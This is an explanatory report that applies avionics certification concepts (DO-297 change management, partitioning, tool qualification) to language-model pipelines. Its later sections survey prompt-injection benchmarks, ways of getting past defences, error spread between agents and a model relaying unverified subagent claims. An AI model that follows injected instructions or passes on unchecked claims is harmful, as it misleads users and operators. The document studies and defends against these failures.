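The evidence from Tasks 1 to 4 covers particular versions of the parts in one configuration. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and in that time suppliers correct defects, replace discontinued chips and sell new functions. DO-297 covers such changes in Task 5 and the reuse of accepted parts in Task 6. A reused part often needs changes, and then both tasks apply.

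EASA's guidance on changes applies long before the aircraft enters service. It takes effect once a supplier has delivered a component for the next stage of work and the companies have fixed a baseline, the version against which they record later changes. If the fuel supplier corrects a mistake a week after delivering its software to the integrator, the companies have to manage the correction as a change.

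### Tracing the effects of a change

Engineers begin with a change impact analysis, in which they work out what the change could affect and which existing evidence no longer applies. They then integrate the changed part again and redo the affected checks. These include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work. EASA wants the analysis to consider three levels:

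| Level | Invented example | Evidence to reopen first |
|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | The fuel application's memory rises from 6 MB to 8 MB | The total for all partitions, and the configuration tables |
| Platform or module | The vendor corrects the operating system's message service | Task 1 tests of that service, and the applications that use it |
| Application | The fuel supplier changes the formula for the shape of a tank | Task 2 tests of the fuel application, and the applications that read its figure |

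A change at one level often affects others. Suppose the new tank formula raises the fuel application's longest running time from 7.2 to 10.4 milliseconds. The application no longer fits its 10-millisecond window, so the integrator has to give it more time, perhaps by shortening the window of another supplier's application. In that case, the second supplier's timing evidence has to be re-examined too.

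No company can follow such a chain alone. The operating system vendor knows what it changed, the fuel supplier knows which services its software calls, and the integrator knows how much time is spare. EASA therefore wants the companies to agree on how to tell one another about changes and how to analyse the impact at each level.

Developers can follow the trace data that DO-178C requires from a changed line of code to its requirement and the related tests. But trace data record only intended connections, so they won't show that the new code pushes another application's data out of a shared cache.

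Hardware changes also require another review of the environmental evidence. If a new processor card gives off more heat, the unchanged cards beside it may run too hot. EASA asks for a module-by-module comparison with the arrangement that passed the original tests. If a module's surroundings are still within its environmental usage domain, the applicant can keep that module's existing test results.

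### Adding an application to a busy schedule

The value of partitioning is easiest to see when an integrator adds an application. Another invented platform has one core and a schedule that repeats every 100 milliseconds, all of it available to partitions. Application A runs for 20 of every 50 milliseconds. B runs for 15 milliseconds and C for 20, each once per cycle. Together they use 75 milliseconds of each cycle, which leaves 25 free.

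A new application, D, needs 20 milliseconds per cycle, which would bring the total to 95. The cycle has enough time for D, but only if the integrator splits B, C or D into two windows. A's two windows leave two gaps of 30 milliseconds, so two of the other three applications would have to share a gap, and even the smallest pair needs 35 milliseconds.

| Schedule (ms) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
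| Before the change | 0–20, 50–70 | 20–35 | 70–90 | none |
| D split | 0–20, 50–70 | 20–35 | 70–90 | 35–50, 90–95 |
| C split | 0–20, 50–70 | 20–35 | 35–50, 70–75 | 75–95 |
| B split | 0–20, 50–70 | 20–30, 90–95 | 70–90 | 30–50 |

Whichever application the integrator splits, its supplier has to re-examine the timing. Splitting D requires the least rework here, because A, B and C keep their existing windows. D's supplier may have tested it in a single 20-millisecond window, perhaps for another aircraft, and those results don't apply to windows of 15 and 5 milliseconds.

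D now starts at 35 milliseconds and finishes at 95, so it takes 60 milliseconds instead of 20. If it reads a sensor at the start and sends its result at the end, the reading is by then three times as old as in the tests. D may also need more processor time. If its longest run took 19.8 milliseconds and reloading the cache at the start of the second window adds 0.4, D needs 20.2 milliseconds and misses its deadline, unless the integrator extends the second window into the 5 milliseconds that are still free.

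The integrator could avoid the split by starting A's second window at 55 milliseconds instead of 50. B and D would fill the first gap, which would then be 35 milliseconds long, and C would run from 75 to 95. But A would run at intervals of 55 and 45 milliseconds. If A is a control program whose calculations assume a steady 50-millisecond interval, its supplier has to show that it tolerates the uneven intervals, which could easily take more work than retesting D. C's supplier, and anyone who uses C's output, would also have to check that starting C 5 milliseconds later causes no problems.

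With D split, the evidence for the other three applications still holds. Each supplier showed that its application meets its requirements with a given set of memory, time windows and messages, and none of these has changed. Partitioning keeps D out of A's time and memory, so A will behave as it did before D was added and does not need to be retested alongside D. On a multicore processor, this would hold only if A's allotted time already covered the delay that an application like D could cause from another core.

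The integrator still has to check that the whole set stays within the platform's usage domain for memory and number of partitions, and that the new configuration tables are correct. If D reads data from A, the integrator also has to analyse the two together. If D's failure conditions require level A and the platform's core software meets only level C, fitting D into the schedule is not enough.

After the change, 5 milliseconds are free. The next supplier that asks for 6 will force a change to somebody's accepted window.

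### When the platform itself changes

Correcting the kernel can take more work than adding a new application. Suppose the vendor fixes a fault in the code that switches between partitions, and each switch now takes 0.2 milliseconds longer. The schedule with D split has six windows, so switching takes 1.2 milliseconds more per cycle. If the platform counts switching time as part of each window, applications have 0.2 milliseconds less to run in every window. An application whose longest run takes 19.9 milliseconds then no longer fits a 20-millisecond window.

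All four suppliers have to check their margins, even if their software never calls the changed code. The platform supplier has to repeat the tests that try to break the partitioning, because the change affects one of the mechanisms that provide it. Until that evidence is complete, nobody can use partitioning to argue that the applications are unaffected.

### Configuration tables and the tools that write them

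When the integrator adds D, the existing system changes mainly in its configuration tables. EASA treats these tables like software, so each new version needs the same care as the old one. If the program that generates them is told only to fit four applications into 100 milliseconds, it may produce a valid schedule that moves B and C unnecessarily, and their timing must then be verified again. The integrator can avoid this by holding the existing windows fixed, then comparing the old and new tables entry by entry and explaining any difference outside D's entries.

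EASA sets the qualification level of a tool according to the damage its errors could do and the level of the component it supports. Level 1 is the strictest:

| Level of the component | Tool whose output becomes part of the system | Checking tool whose results also justify omitting other work | Checking tool with no such further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
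| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The integrator can avoid qualifying a generator of level A tables to the strictest level by checking its output with an independent program. This checker would need only tool qualification level 5, or level 4 if the integrator also relied on its results to omit other checks. Qualifying the small checker would probably cost much less than qualifying the large generator. However, the checker can find only errors that it has the information to recognise. It would detect two partitions with overlapping memory, but not that the integrator had typed 4 MB instead of 6 MB into the request that both programs read.

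### Using a part again

Reusing a platform under Task 6 means comparing the new aircraft's temperatures, power supply, applications and failure conditions with the assumptions in the original data. The loss of the first Ariane 5 shows why this matters, since its inertial reference systems had worked well on the slower Ariane 4.

The applicant needs access to the original data to make the comparison, but another company may own them. The FAA strongly suggests that the companies record their plans for reuse at the start of the first project, because ownership of the compliance data depends on their agreements. DO-297 likewise advises developers to prepare for reuse during Tasks 1 and 2. A supplier that waits for a second customer may find that nobody recorded the assumptions behind the first acceptance.

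Both agencies also let an applicant propose the means of compliance it used to certify an earlier system, if the authority accepted that means as equivalent to DO-297. The new system's architecture, design concepts, development process and certification approach must be similar to those of the earlier one.

### Letters and authorisations

The FAA and EASA differ most over how an authority should record its acceptance of a part. Under the FAA's circular AC 20-170, revised in 2013, a company may ask for a component acceptance letter, but doing so is optional and does not affect approval of the complete system. The letter lets later projects use the component without examining its compliance data in detail again.

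The FAA issues these letters for modules and applications, but not for complete systems. It requires the component to be part of an actual aircraft or engine project, and normally issues the letter only after that project has finished. An operating system or a general-purpose computing module that doesn't depend on the integration can receive its letter earlier. Companies based outside the United States can't receive one, because no FAA certification office is responsible for them.

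An FAA acceptance letter covers one exact version of a component. If the supplier changes the component "in any manner", the letter lapses, because at least the configuration index will differ. The supplier can apply for a new letter by showing that the changed component meets DO-297's guidance for Task 5, and most of the existing evidence may still apply after a small correction. The rule makes it clear which version the FAA accepted, but it would poorly suit products updated every few weeks, such as some language models.

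EASA can't issue such letters. It also rejects the FAA's separate letters for reusable software components, which an operating system vendor might otherwise use. This probably affects vendors that sell only software the most.

Authorisations under two European technical standard orders (ETSOs) bring formal credit in Europe. ETSO-2C153 covers platforms and modules. ETSO-C214 covers applications integrated with a platform that has an ETSO-2C153 authorisation. Applicants can add applications to the "open" class of ETSO-C214 but not to the "closed" class.

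| Form of credit | What the authority accepts | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| FAA component acceptance letter | One version of a module or application, for the objectives stated | The activities listed in the letter's data sheet |
| ETSO-2C153 | The platform or module (Task 1) | Tasks 2 and 3, and anything deferred to Task 4 |
| ETSO-C214, open | The platform (Task 1) and the applications that the change doesn't affect (Task 2) | Task 2 for new or affected applications, and Task 3 |
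| ETSO-C214, closed | The platform, applications and their integration (Tasks 1 to 3) | Showing how far the credit extends, and installing the system properly |

Suppose the platform with A, B and C has an open authorisation. If the integrator splits D, the applicant keeps the credit for the platform and the three existing applications, but has to do Task 2 for D and Task 3 for the new configuration. If the integrator splits C instead, the applicant also has to revisit C's evidence. With a closed authorisation, the applicant would start with more credit but couldn't add D under it.

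An authorisation does not establish that a platform suits a particular aircraft. The applicant also has to disable any platform functions it doesn't use, or show that they can't interfere with the rest. EASA extends the credit to other authorities' standards only if the technical requirements are equivalent.

Applicants in Europe can do without an authorisation by formally reviewing each component as they complete it, recording which objectives it meets, and using those records in later stages. EASA calls this incremental component qualification. Under this approach, the applicant remains responsible for the whole demonstration, whereas the holder of an ETSO authorisation takes responsibility for the part the authorisation covers.

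The FAA is moving towards the European system. Its draft circular, AC 20-170A, follows EASA's document closely and offers formal credit through the American orders TSO-C153a and TSO-C214, which also has open and closed classes. The draft would cancel the 2013 circular and drop its procedure for component acceptance letters. The FAA's guidance list *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, last updated in May 2024, already included TSO-C153a beside the 2013 circular.

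As of early October 2026, there is no confirmation that the FAA has finalised AC 20-170A. ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a monthly list from a trade association of aircraft repair companies, dates the draft to 4 May, with comments due by 29 May. The draft is no longer in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, where the deadlines now fall in December, but its absence shows only that the comment period has closed. Unless AC 20-170A appears in the Dynamic Regulatory System, where the FAA publishes final circulars, applicants should assume that the 2013 version still applies, including the letters.

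### Defects that everyone shares

Suppliers often deliver software with known defects that they have judged acceptable, each recorded in an open problem report. The supplier of a single-function computer can judge a defect by its effect on that function, but a platform supplier can't, because the effect depends on how each application uses the faulty service.

Suppose a platform's message service loses a little memory each time it discards a message. After running continuously for about 300 hours, it has no memory left for new messages, and the sampling ports keep supplying the last values they received. The cabin lighting stays at its current brightness, and nobody notices. Flight management checks the age of the fuel figure and warns the crew that it is out of date. A third application displays hydraulic pressure but doesn't check the age of its data, so it would show normal pressure during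 a leak.

The same defect is trivial for the lighting and possibly dangerous for the pressure display. The platform supplier may never have heard of the display and can't know this. The applicant therefore has to assess a platform defect for every function that uses the affected resource, even indirectly, because an application that never uses the faulty service may rely on another that does.

Five open reports on a platform with 20 functions could require 100 such judgements. Each new function adds five more, even if the platform hasn't changed. Because several companies contribute to these judgements, EASA recommends that they classify defects on a common scale, so that "minor" means the same thing to the platform supplier as to the integrator.

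Correcting the defect would change the platform, which can mean re-examining the evidence for every application on it. The companies may reasonably prefer a workaround, such as restarting the platform every 200 hours. Testing under normal traffic would not be enough to show that this works. If a faulty unit doubled the number of discarded messages, the memory would run out after about 150 hours, before the restart.

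Aviation authorities have issued airworthiness directives, which order operators to correct an unsafe condition, requiring operators of the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 to cycle the aircraft's power periodically. The cause was a problem with the common core system on the 787 and with the avionics network on the A350. Many functions depend on each of these systems, so one defect became a concern for the whole aircraft.

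Such a restart does not fix the cause, so airlines have to repeat it until the manufacturer installs a corrected version. Meanwhile, the protection depends on maintenance staff doing the restart on time, and they took no part in the platform's acceptance.

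## Language models that share a context window

Di Vito's test of partitioning compares an application's results on the shared computer with its results when it runs alone. Engineers can try the same test on text by running one component with and without another component's output in its context window and comparing the results. A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so two runs on the same input may differ, and engineers have to compare how often each result occurs over many runs.

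Suppose the travel model books a suitable hotel in 97 percent of runs when its context window holds only the e-mail model's summary. A third model then starts adding restaurant recommendations to the same window. If the travel model's success rate falls to 90 percent, the recommendations have interfered with the travel model, although they contain nothing about hotels.

### How added text reaches the output

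Before each call, ordinary software fills the context window by joining the operator's system instructions, the user's request, the results of tool calls and any messages from other models into one sequence. The model receives this sequence as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers.

In each layer, the model uses a step called attention to update a token's numbers by adding a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. The model scores how relevant each earlier token is, and a token with score *s* gets the weight *e*^*s* divided by the sum of *e*^*s* over all the scored tokens. Since *e*^*s* is always positive, every scored token gets some weight, however small. The last token's numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. Once chosen, that token joins the sequence and can affect everything after it.

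In a simplified example, the travel model needs the date of the Lisbon meeting, which is one token with a score of 8. Irrelevant tokens score 0. If the summary also mentions last year's Lisbon meeting, that meeting's date could score 8 as well.

| Other tokens in the window | Weight on the correct date |
|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant | 98% |
| 1,000 irrelevant | 75% |
| 50 irrelevant and last year's date | 50% |

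Real models repeat this step many times in parallel over dozens of layers, and they learn in training to give most irrelevant text very little weight. But the model computes the scores itself, so the operator can't set them to zero for a particular sender the way an integrator can leave a connection out of the configuration tables.

Developers insert markers to show where the system instructions end and a tool result begins. These markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, so they indicate where a passage came from but do not restrict what the passage can affect. A memory management unit (MMU), by contrast, blocks a forbidden write whatever the application does. On many processors it can also label an area of memory as data, so that the processor will not execute anything stored there. No equivalent circuit or program outside a language model can make the model treat a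 paragraph as data.

### Ports and free text

The fuel application and flight management also exchange data, so sharing information is not the problem by itself. Their channel fixes more about the exchange in advance than a shared context window does.

| | Fuel figure through a partition port | Summary placed in a context window |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | One port, named in the configuration tables | Any component whose text the software adds, and anyone whose words that component repeats |
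| Receiver | The ports listed in the tables | The model, for every later step of its work |
| Size | A fixed maximum | Anything that fits in the window |
| Type | One kind of message, such as a quantity in kilograms | Any statement, question or request |
| Effect on the receiver | Changes a value that its program uses | Can change the value and also what the model does next |

A wrong fuel figure makes flight management calculate the wrong range, but it can't make flight management change its route or stop checking the age of its data, because those steps are in flight management's own program, in memory that the fuel application can't reach. The e-mail model's summary can affect the travel model's steps as well as its data. One sentence might contain the date of the meeting and the next a request for a reservation by Friday, and the travel model has to infer from the wording which is information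 and which is a request.

Sharing a context window can cause two kinds of failure. In ordinary interference, irrelevant or mistaken text makes the answer worse, even if nobody intended it to. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions in its input data as though its operator had written them. An advertisement can cause this by accident, but most research concerns attackers who do so deliberately.

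### Irrelevant text

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a direct test of ordinary interference in a large model. The developers asked the model factual questions after four worked examples, first without any documents and then with documents that supported the examples but didn't contain the answer to the new question. The irrelevant documents reduced scores by 30 to 40 percent, so a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents would answer about 36 to 42 with them. Training the model on questions surrounded by irrelevant text cut the loss to 10 percent, or 54 correct answers in the same example.

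*NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, nanochat, also did worse with an irrelevant document than with none, by 3.2 percentage points on one set of questions and 1.5 on another. Its accuracy on one of the sets fell from 0.447 to 0.378 as the number of irrelevant documents rose from one to four, even though a document containing the answer was always present.

Text that resembles the right answer reduces a model's retrieval accuracy far more than text on another subject. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve one item from a context window that also held 50 distracting ones. It always succeeded when none of the 50 resembled the target. One confusable item reduced accuracy to 0.67, two reduced it to 0.33, and when all 50 were confusable the model never succeeded. Each figure comes from only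 15 trials, so the values are rough, but the fall from 15 correct answers to 5 with two confusable items is too large to attribute to chance.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model, using prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" with an unrelated statement added. The model still processed the subject of the question normally. However, some of its attention heads (units that each compute one set of attention weights), which the study calls intrusion heads, attended to the unrelated statement. When they did, the direct support for the right answer weakened.

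Instructions can also interfere with one another. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gave five models between 1 and 20 rules in a single system message, and the share of tests they passed fell quickly towards zero as the number of rules rose. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and current ones can probably follow more rules. Similarly, in Task 3, six applications each fitted the schedule but together exceeded it. If the travel team tested its ten rules and the e-mail team its own ten, neither would learn how a model behaves with all twenty.

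None of these experiments used the strongest current models, and the training result suggests that developers can remove much of the effect. They probably cannot remove all of it, because a model that ignored everything outside the question could not use documents.

### Errors passed from one model to another

Unlike irrelevant text, a false statement in a relevant message isn't a failure of partitioning. The receiver has to check for it, just as it would for a wrong fuel figure sent through the correct port. The evidence suggests that pipelines often lack such checks.

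Some of the growth in errors comes simply from adding agents, which are models that work through a task with repeated tool calls. Suppose five agents each complete one part of a job, each makes a mistake 5 percent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If a coordinating agent reads everything and catches three mistakes in four, the probability falls to about 6 percent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that, without a coordinator, the system's failure rate can't exceed one agent's failure rate multiplied by the number of agents.

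That paper also cites measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with a central coordinator. Under the theorem's assumptions, a factor of 17.2 requires at least 18 agents, so the theorem alone cannot explain that growth in a smaller team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the weakness of independent agents to the lack of checks between them, which lets each mistake pass straight into the combined output.

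Adding a reviewer may not be enough to stop errors from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers used six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In each, they planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent ended up with the error, including in setups where some agents were assigned to review or quality control. Because the researchers planted the error, the result measures how far errors spread, not how often they arise.

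In a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. It spread faster where several agents reported to the same one, because an agent was more likely to accept an error it received repeatedly. If the receiver had a 30 percent chance of accepting the error at each mention, three mentions would raise that chance to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. The receiver may treat the three mentions as independent confirmation even though they all come from one source.

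The best-known catalogue of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it as sorting 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, grouped into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the task. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). But a language model did the labelling, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models acting as judges can disagree about why the same run failed.

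*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a typical case of inadequate checking, in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. In another of its cases, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

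*MAESTRO* also found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any hard error signal. For example, a summary that gives the wrong date for the Lisbon meeting can be grammatical and arrive on time, so the software that passes it on detects no error.

The problem also occurs in newer and larger models. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another of its models review the draft alignment section of the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents to the user without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse multi-agent settings.

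Error propagation may still be predictable from tests of the parts, which is what an integrator would want. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used a model of the connections between them to predict the effect on the final answer. Across six workflows and three models, the predicted and actual severity of the effect had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the method had ordered the test conditions perfectly. A direct statistical prediction that ignored the connections reached 0.47. An integrator can use the method to identify designs that are likely to be fragile, but it doesn't set a limit on how badly any of them can fail, and it was tested only on models from one family, Qwen.

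### Current rates of prompt injection

Rates of successful injection have fallen a long way in a year. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks collected in public competitions, in which hidden text tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in an earlier Gray Swan test got through that model's defences 4.7 percent of the time, and 100 attempts gave an attacker a 63 percent chance. In its card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic gives these figures for 1,130 attacks:

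| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the others may have had some. On a later and larger set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Sol's rate was 20.0 percent on the earlier set and 27.0 percent on the later one, the figures for Astra and Opus 5 aren't comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to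 follow some malicious instructions.

Independent figures vary much more. Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, puts the chance of a compromise across 15 attacks at 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models, which many companies use for their pipelines, generally did worse than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7 percent for one open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

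*INFUSE* (2026), a separate benchmark, ran injection attacks on models from several families. A judging model classified 19.6 percent of the runs as compromised, and a simpler automatic check flagged 15.4 percent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to mislead 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The attackers could see the full conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

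A model's injection rate also depends heavily on where the text comes from. Anthropic tested its models in coding, where the hostile text sits in files and tool results, and in web browsing, using different attacks in each. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed 0.45 percent of the attacks in coding and 29.7 percent in browsing. Testing a timing-critical application on one processor gives little assurance about another, and an injection rate measured in one setting seems to give just as little assurance about another setting.

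### Training a model to rank its instructions

Everything in the window can influence everything else, but developers reply that this influence is harmless if the model gives it the proper weight, and they train models to do so. The model learns to rank the system's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, and to give text in tool results no authority. A well-trained travel model would read the hotel's advertisement and not book a room, because neither the traveller nor the operator asked for one.

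In an OpenAI experiment on its small GPT-5 Mini, training the model to prioritize higher-ranking instructions raised the share of conflicts between system and user that it resolved correctly from 0.84 to 0.95. The share rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 for those between system and developer. On OpenAI's internal tests of attacks planted in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of 18. When users directly tried to override higher-ranking instructions, Astra kept following those instructions in 99.99 percent of cases.

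However, the reply falls short of EASA's definition of robust partitioning. The isolation has to hold in all circumstances, and the mechanism that provides it sits outside the applications it separates. Here, the receiving model ranks the instructions itself. This is closer to flight management checking the fuel figure for plausibility, a sensible precaution in a receiver but not one that any certifier would accept in place of the MMU.

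The check is also limited by the range of attacks used in training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained two versions of a small model on successful attacks, one on 7,132 from one automated tool and the other on 4,282 from another. They then tested both against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The larger collection, which was mostly rewordings of a few tricks, gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

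The same team then rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques. Models trained on the results followed fewer than 0.5 percent of standard attacks, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 vulnerable tasks. Anthropic warns against fixed sets of known attacks for this reason, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

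Companies also add checks outside the model. Anthropic uses probes that look for injected instructions in tool results and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 129 browser scenarios, 3.7 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without these checks and none succeeded with both in place. This is closer to enforcement, since the classifier can stop an action regardless of the model's output. But these checks also rely on recognising patterns, so they can miss an attack. A detector can also block too much. PromptGuard, a tool that discards any document it classifies as suspicious, blocked slightly more of one type of attack than the retrained model did, but the agent using it completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks. Anyone who could put suspicious wording into an e-mail could have stopped the agent from using that e-mail, so one component's text would still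 disrupt another's work.

### When a low rate might be enough

No prompt-injection result so far meets the standard of robust partitioning, and a test with no successful attacks wouldn't establish it either. If an attack succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 129 scenarios, that chance is still 5 percent when *r* is 2.3 percent, so a test with no successes is compatible with a true rate of about one scenario in 43. Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit would fall to 0.23 percent, but attempts on the same scenario probably aren't independent.

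Aviation accepts non-zero failure rates for whole systems, depending on how severe the effects are, so a pipeline's operator could reasonably ask what a successful injection would do. Suppose a travel agency's models read 10,000 e-mails a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. If 0.2 percent of attacks succeed, the agency would expect about seven successful attacks a year. If the worst outcome is a hotel room that staff can cancel free of charge, seven a year costs almost nothing. If the model can also pay invoices from travellers' accounts, the same rate may be unacceptable.

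Attacks are more like design errors than the random hardware failures that calculation assumes, because an attacker looks for an input that triggers the failure and then reuses it. The weaknesses can also be uneven. In Anthropic's coding results for Opus 5, only 0.56 percent of 8,000 attempts succeeded, about 45 in all, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If an attacker had found one text that misled the travel model half the time and sent it to all 10,000 inboxes on the same day, the agency would have had 5,000 false bookings instead of seven in a year. Pipelines that share a model also share its weaknesses, and the same attack can work on different models. In the public competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time.

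A low rate could therefore be enough where a hijacked model can do only limited, reversible harm, even if every attack on a given day succeeds. Extra checks help if they fail for different reasons from the model. If a probe misses one attack in ten and a classifier misses one in ten, both miss only one in a hundred, provided that wording that gets past one is no more likely to get past the other. Anthropic designed its two layers to fail independently, but somebody has to show that no single input defeats both, as with a pair of redundant computers.

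## Shared tools, stored memory and model servers

Developers can prevent much of this interference by giving each model its own context window, so that the restaurant recommendations don't enter the travel model's context. But the models may still use the same tools, read and write the same files, and run on computers that also process other users' requests.

| Shared resource | How one user affects another | Avionics mechanism that is usually missing |
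|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool added for one model changes another model's choices and answers | A fixed set of ports for each application, with the sender known to the platform |
| Stored memory and files | A mistake in one run misleads later runs | A restart from a known state, and age limits on data |
| Model servers | Other customers' requests change numerical results, and response times reveal what they have sent | Protection against simultaneous users of the same processor, and a cache that the kernel empties between them |

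### Tools

Before each call, the software around a model usually lists the name and description of each available tool in the model's context window. Many pipelines get these lists through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to tools. Under MCP, a tool server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a host is the application that connects the model to tool servers. If the host offers every tool to every model, a developer who adds a restaurant search for a new model also adds a description of that search to the travel model's context window, even though nobody has changed the travel model.

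Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, published in September 2025, uses the term tool-space interference for cases where reasonable tools or agents make the whole less effective when they are present together. In its example, a team of agents can reach GitHub, a service that stores software projects, through a web browser, the command line or a dedicated tool. If one agent switches to a different branch (a separate line of work on the same code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. Another agent may then edit the wrong version, even though every tool works as designed.

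An unneeded tool can also affect a model that never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, first without tools and then with a related tool that could not supply the answer. For example, a model was asked about weather instruments when it had a tool that looks up the current weather.

| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | How often the model called the tool |
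|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Overall, correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so it would have scored well on a test of whether it avoids calling irrelevant tools. But it tended to treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. When asked about the anemometer, which it had identified correctly without the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

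Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and newer models may handle the problem better. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the share of correct answers by up to 45.6 percentage points, although it made some models less likely to use the tool when they needed it. But an integrator can't tell whether the model in a pipeline is affected without testing it with that pipeline's set of tools.

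A tool can also keep a model from using information it already has. In *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026), a tool server supplied data in its instructions, and 23 of 24 models used the data almost every time. When the server also offered a search tool, nine of the models used the supplied data in fewer than 15 percent of trials.

A model's behavior can depend on how many tools it is shown and in what order. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on computer tasks, normally showing it only the tools for the current application, in alphabetical order. When shown all 158 tools at once, the model was less likely to use any of them. Shuffling the tool descriptions also substantially affected its performance. On an aircraft, rearranging the port entries in a configuration table would not change the fuel application's calculation.

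The number of tools adds up much as processor time does. Most of the tool servers in Microsoft's survey offered four tools or fewer, and OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 in total. Six servers with four tools each would bring the total to 24. Adding other components to an agent can also reduce its performance. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a small Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 on a question-answering test with tools alone and 0.177 with every component tested. These are averages over ten repetitions, and tools alone did better in eight of them.

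A partition port has a maximum message size, but MCP had no guidance on how much text a tool may return. One tool in Microsoft's survey returned 557,766 tokens on average, more than the 400,000 that fit in GPT-5's context window. MCP also has a flag for errors, but tool servers use it unreliably. A language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag, or 59 percent, described an error. That figure is approximate because a model did the judging, but a host that relied on the flag would still miss many failures.

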